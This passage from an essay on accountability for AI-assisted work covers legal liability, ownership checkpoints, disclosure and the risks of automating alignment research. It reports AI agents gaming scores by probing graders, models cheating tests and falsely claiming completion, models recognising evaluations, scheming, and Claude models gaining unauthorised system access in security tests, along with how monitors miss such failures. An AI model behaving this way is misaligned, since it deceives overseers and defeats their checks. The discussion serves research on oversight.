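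Making firms provide the time and tools for checking seems more promising, because firms decide how much work to take on. The SRA already requires effective supervision, and the court in *Ayinde* called on leaders of the profession to take practical measures. A written policy is not enough. Pinsent Masons warned in its policy that AI can fabricate material and required a qualified person to check all client work, yet the senior associate testified that she had not known about AI hallucinations.

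A useful test from Stanford Law School is to ask which forms of checking would grow if an organisation used its AI system a hundred times as much. In the example above, the research group would need 200 hours of checking a week to maintain its old standard. If it can't do that much checking, it should publish fewer reports or say which ones nobody has fully checked.

### What developers owe

Making developers share liability would pressure the companies best able to reduce a model's errors for all its users. At present, a professional who uses a model can't pass accountability to its developer. Legal Futures' *SRA* reports that the regulator has told law firms they can't delegate accountability to an external provider. A firm may be able to recover some losses under its contract with the provider, but it still has to answer to its clients and the court.

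Developers can also be liable. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, a German court has held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. But Google publishes those summaries itself, without an outside editor approving them, so the ruling may not extend to a model that drafts a report for somebody else to sign.

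The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data. A company that lost money by relying on a faulty analysis would probably have no claim under it.

Shared liability would also require someone to examine the cause of each error, which the signer rule avoids. The developer could point to the model's repeated warnings in the insolvency case and to the researcher's false assurance in the test-set example. Replay tests could help, because a developer has a weaker defence if its model makes the same serious mistake from a sound prompt and accurate files. Even then, it would be sensible to keep the signer accountable to readers and let the signer's organisation seek a contribution from the developer,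 so that readers don't have to wait for the organisation and the developer to settle their dispute.

### Checkpoints for judgments nobody owns

The signer rule doesn't prevent unowned judgments, because the signer may be unable to defend the text. Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", at which a person must be able to explain a judgment, endorse it, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. An institution would choose the judgments that matter most, and nobody would have to record every prompt and revision. In peer review, these judgments might be the assessments of a paper's novelty and weaknesses, and the final recommendation. In journalism, they might include how a journalist frames the facts and interprets sources.

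ICML's Policy B forbids reviewers to ask a model about a paper's strengths and weaknesses, whereas Ye would accept a model's criticism if the reviewer can defend it. ICML's rule makes it more likely that the judgment is the reviewer's own, but it also rules out useful objections from models, which can find problems that experts miss.

In the test-set example, the obvious place for a checkpoint is the claim that the training change caused the fall in false answers. A colleague could ask the editor how they know the second test set wasn't easier. The editor would have to open the files or admit they don't know, and either would probably stop the report from going out as written.

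Ye's paper proposes checkpoints but does not test whether they work. The insolvency case shows how one could fail. Before approving the second letter, the senior associate rightly asked where the quotation came from, but accepted a wrong answer. The junior then used the model to turn that answer into a detailed legal explanation. A checkpoint would work better if the person had to point to the evidence, which would have been impossible here because the quoted words were not in the real rule.

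### Disclosure, and why people hide their use of AI

Disclosure rules are easier to administer than checkpoints, but they don't ensure that an author can defend the argument. A statement that the authors used AI also doesn't show whether the AI corrected the grammar or supplied the conclusion. Ye recommends describing the role the AI played.

Disclosure can still help whoever checks the work next. The partner and the senior associate might have looked up the rule if they had known its text came from a model. Mullen thought supervisors should require juniors to check every reference an AI gives them and to report whether they used AI and whether they checked its output. It is especially useful for juniors to say what they checked, because the supervisor then knows where to look.

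However, people often have good reasons to keep quiet about using AI. Ye describes a 2026 study by Xiao and others, who interviewed managers, editors and journalists in Chinese newsrooms. Journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate, but were often reluctant to discuss it because colleagues might take it as a sign of laziness or weak editorial standards. Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which workers hide their own methods and see only other people's finished work. Newsrooms then have little chance to agree on which uses are acceptable.

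Stricter disclosure rules could make this worse if honest people lose credit and only those who carelessly hide their AI use get caught. Ye suggests giving workers a way to disclose AI assistance without immediate punishment. This means treating permitted use as normal and reserving penalties for failing to check the work or lying about it. It needn't protect someone who knowingly submits false material or breaks an agreement not to use AI.

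Mullen's ruling gives lawyers one reason to be candid. If the firm had admitted what happened and apologised in its answer to the court's second query, Mullen might only have ensured that the firm covered its clients' costs for the first letter.

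## What follows for alignment research written with AI?

The signed report in the test-set example is a small piece of alignment research, because it is about whether a change in training made an AI system more truthful. A developer who believes the report may use the same change on its next model. Developers also use AI for more and more of this research, so an undetected error could affect the model that drafts the next report.

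### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal work. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated them. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, but AI did none of it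 entirely alone.

The estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so the share for alignment research could be higher or lower. It is also an AI's rating of AI work, which outsiders can't easily check. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted that evidence to avoid helping competitors.

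People at the company also review only a tiny part of what its agents do. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. The monitors check for dangerous actions, not faulty reasoning, so they would probably not flag a report like the one in the example.

### Why a wrong conclusion can survive

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why alignment research is harder to check than most AI research. Someone who wants a model to write better code can test the code by running it. But nobody can safely test whether a very capable model is aligned by letting it control something important and waiting to see if it does harm.

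Researchers therefore measure proxies. They may test whether a model answers honestly, examine its internal activations, or try a technique on a weaker model. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the model in real use. This is a hard-to-supervise task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement on it is systematically unreliable.

The test-set example involves three inferences of increasing difficulty. Anyone with the files can check that the rate of false answers was lower on the second set. Running both versions of the system again on the same questions could show whether the training change lowered the rate. But even a perfect experiment of this kind wouldn't show that the system had become more truthful in situations the questions don't cover, because it might only have learned to do well on this type of question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence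 about risk should be transparent*, has the same worry about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, because it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them.

Most sciences can tolerate errors of judgement because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists gave up the idea after new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity, and it did little harm in the meantime. In alignment research, developers may discover a mistake when a model they wrongly thought was safe does harm. An editor could still explain the error then, but correcting the report might no longer help.

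This concern applies mainly to systems far more capable than today's. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about how much risk such systems would pose.

### The argument that automation hides errors

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The agents and human researchers collect evidence about the next model and estimate the probability that it is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that unintended errors could be enough to make the plan fail, even without deliberate sabotage by a scheming model.

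They distinguish two kinds of failure. In an output-level failure, a single study reaches a wrong conclusion, as the report did in the test-set example. In an aggregation-level failure, every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, but somebody combines them wrongly, usually by treating them as more independent than they are. The person who wrote the overall assessment then introduced the error that mattered, and the editors of the separate studies may have introduced none.

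Output-level errors are already common when tasks are very hard. Citing the developers' documents, Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and an impossible task gives a model no honest way to pass, so these rates don't show how often ordinary research contains such errors. Bowkis and colleagues also say many of these errors are fairly easy to catch today, but they expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

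They give five reasons why reviewers may find AI errors harder to spot than human ones. One is that training on human approval creates optimisation pressure that tends to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they don't. The experiments on human feedback support this only when the people giving feedback can't check the answers.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. In an example from the paper, a research agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the name, it may detect that it is being tested, and its good behaviour is then weak evidence. This mistake takes seconds to fix once somebody thinks to check file names. Other clues may be harder to remove, because models can sometimes identify a text's author from its style.

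The unfamiliar mistakes AI makes are a better reason to use more than one kind of reviewer than to avoid AI. In one biology benchmark, models found an unstated step that human experts had missed, so reviewers who tend to miss different things can catch what the others overlook.

Another reason is that agents can produce more studies than people have time to read carefully, and a larger body of evidence contains more unnoticed connections. Future solutions may also rest on arguments that people cannot follow. This reason is the most speculative of the five, since the developers of one team of automated researchers say they can still understand its ideas and need far less time to verify them than to come up with them.

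AI-written studies are likely to share errors, because copies of one model have the same weights and training data. Human researchers also share some biases, but they have different training and habits.

### Ten studies with one shared flaw

Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

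0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. Now suppose that there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would make all ten wrong, such as a test that the model can recognise. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher.

Checking the studies one at a time would not reveal the difference. Each study can still have a 10% chance of being wrong if, when the shared flaw is absent, it has a 5.3% chance of going wrong for reasons of its own:

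0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10

On average, one in ten studies is wrong whether the errors are independent or come from a shared flaw, but a shared flaw tends to produce the errors all at once instead of spreading them out.

Unanimous agreement is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If the shared flaw is absent, the chance that all ten studies are right is about 58%, because one or more will often go wrong separately. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and all ten studies agree, the chance that they are all wrong is

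0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.58) ≈ 8%

If twenty such studies agreed, the figure would rise to about 13%, because twenty studies with only separate errors would rarely all agree. Adding one study that avoids the flaw helps much more. If that study also has a 10% chance of error and agrees with the first ten, the chance that all eleven are wrong drops to about 1%.

The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They add that studies can be connected as a group even when no two of them look related, and that a new AI ability can make many of them fail together. For example, if a model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would lose its value at once.

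The same thing could happen in the test-set example. If ten teams used the same two test sets and repeated the researcher's assurance that the sets were comparable, each team's report could credit its training change with an improvement that came from easier questions.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Bowkis and colleagues trace the plan partly to the alignment researcher Jan Leike and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The plan is appealing because each model may be able to do the research needed to align the next, if the next is only slightly more capable.

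Leike also co-authored one of the best demonstrations so far, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). The paper argues that alignment has more promising ideas than people to test them. If agents took over the well-defined problems, researchers would have more time for the vague ones that most need human judgement.

They gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels, which resembles people supervising an AI that is smarter than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

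(trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that reaches 70% closes half the gap and scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

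The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding data that they had not used to develop it. Another method worked on maths but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the method improved the result by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from noise. The team suspects it adapted the method badly.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answer was correct. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, though the point was to learn from the weaker model's labels. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that others should test such methods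 on entirely new datasets, because some of the shortcuts also worked on test questions that differed from the training questions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied those lessons to ten problems that benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy. Their agents wrote a description of each method before seeing any results and could not change it afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the description. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents.

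The agents' best methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one. The comparison favours the agents, since they could revise their methods after seeing scores and the researchers could not. Picking the best of about 150 scored methods also favours lucky ones. Chen and colleagues therefore use the result to argue for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find.

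An AI monitor reviewed every run afterwards and caught the agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). In most of the 39, the agents had rerun the same method to get a better score by chance.

In an early test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is close to one step of the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

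### Who checks the score?

These results answer only part of the argument. They all come from scored tasks, and Chen and colleagues say they may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to move from carrying out ideas to designing good evaluations. But judging whether an evaluation measures alignment is itself hard to supervise. If agents also design the evaluations, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, a flaw in one evaluation will affect every study that relies on it.

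Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at this part of the work. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) gave it some of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and information to focus on. That was one task in June, and newer models may do better.

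Chen and colleagues' own experiment shows how checks can share a weakness. Claude models proposed the methods, monitored the code, looked for cheating, and conducted and judged the main behavioural audits. A blind spot common to Claude models could affect all of these steps. Some benchmarks used fixed scoring rules instead of an AI judge, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

It also shows how easily people can lose information by evaluating results separately. A method failed the capability check only if a model's score dropped by more than chance could explain. With the best method, instruction-following scores fell for all ten problems, including by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but each drop was small enough to pass. Ten drops out of ten are much harder to attribute to chance than any single drop. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse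 in capability, not a smaller loss, but they omit this qualification in their conclusion, where they write that the methods work "while preserving general capabilities".

Mechanical checks are most useful when they cover the whole claim, as a proof checker does for a correctly stated theorem. Reproducing a result is a more limited check. CORE-Bench tests whether models can rerun a published paper's code and obtain its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A model that reran the test-set analysis would confirm only the two rates.

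Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions for tasks that nobody can score reliably. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to judge and hope that the skill carries over. They would then need to predict how training generalises, which Carlsmith has proposed studying in detail. They could also split a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate it until a person only has to settle one disputed point. But splitting works best when the parts combine by simple logic, and there is no existing method for recombining ten probabilities that may all depend on the same assumption.

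### An outside review of a safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a chain of claims for why its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model in most situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence. It says that its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones make such misalignment "unlikely", and that two arguments about training make it "somewhat unlikely".

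The combined claim is stronger than any of the four claims that support it. That is reasonable if the four could fail only for separate reasons. But if models behaved better whenever they recognised a test, both the tests of the current models and the experience with earlier ones would be less reliable. Among the limitations of its assessment, Anthropic lists that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

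Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

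The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the reasoning, which a reader who saw only that METR agreed would miss. The difference matters for the next model because limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence with every release.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which limited what they could check. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Examples in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had more access for a second review, published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

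Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has still criticised the company. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers an earlier report from February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR can publish such criticism, but it can't stop a release.

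Outside reviewers can also find it hard to avoid relying on evidence that becomes available late. When METR (2026) reviewed the case for Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This was good evidence, but nobody could have had it before the release.

While preparing for an outside review, Anthropic found an error in a safety analysis it had produced with AI. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the count came from a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, and that staff had relied on an AI agent's search so they could disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed some transcripts of tests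 with internet access. Staff noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and a scan of the missing ones revealed a fourth incident.

The faulty premise was that the search had found every relevant transcript. Someone who reread all 141,000 could have confirmed the three incidents without discovering that others were missing. The search caused the gap, but the people who chose to rely on it could have tested its coverage. Anthropic took responsibility for the result by correcting it publicly. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

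### Practices for research teams

Several practices could help a team catch errors like these before it relies on a report. The evidence for them varies, and some of it comes from other kinds of work.

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Keep raw prompts and drafts | Tested on logs of software agents |
| Name an owner for each key inference | Proposed |
| Replay key analyses with another model | Tested on software agents |
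| Test methods on entirely new data | Tested in automated alignment research |
| Plant known errors to measure reviewers | Tested on journal reviewers, proposed for alignment research |
| Report shared assumptions | Proposed |

Keeping the prompts and drafts takes little effort and makes most of the other practices possible. In the *Seeing the Whole Elephant* tests, a model found the faulty step more often when it could see what each agent had received. Teams should store these records where the agents can't alter them. Wen and colleagues kept their important logs outside the agents' working environment so that no agent could delete them by accident.

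The owner of a key inference would be the person who defends it at one of Ye's ownership checkpoints. In the test-set example, the editor might own the claim that the training change lowered the rate of false answers. Whoever wants to use the change on the next model would own the further claim that the change makes a system more truthful. A team that combines several studies also needs an owner for the claim that the studies' errors are independent, because otherwise each editor may assume somebody else has checked it.

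A team that replays an analysis should give another model the question and the data, but not the first draft or the researcher's assurances. The second model could then detect that one test set is easier. A model from another developer is better than a second copy of the first, though the two models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. If their results differ, the team knows where to look, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who work independently.

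Testing on new data serves a similar purpose for methods that agents have developed. When Wen and colleagues tested one promising method on new data, it failed on coding, which they would not have learned from the original dataset.

A team can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some. Suppose someone hides 20 errors in a set of reports, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 6 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers catch about 60%, so the reports probably contained about 10 real errors, of which 4 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would leave between about 2 and 10 real errors. The true number may be higher, because planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones. The team also needs a list of the planted errors so that it can remove them all before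 anyone uses the reports.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder version for alignment research. One group would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with an agent's help. This would show which types of error each method of review misses. The hidden errors could include some that can't be found by reading any single paper, such as an assumption that all the papers share.

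Each study could make such assumptions visible by listing the datasets, models, measures and theories its conclusion depends on. Someone combining ten studies could then see, for example, that eight used the same honesty test, and count those eight as closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. Safety engineers have proposed a more formal version, a diagram of linked probabilities that shows how doubt about one assumption affects everything that depends on it.

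A list can include only the assumptions people have noticed. To find others, a team could ask a researcher who hasn't read the existing studies to answer the same question with a different test and a different model. If the answer differs, the team can compare the two approaches to find the assumption that caused the difference.
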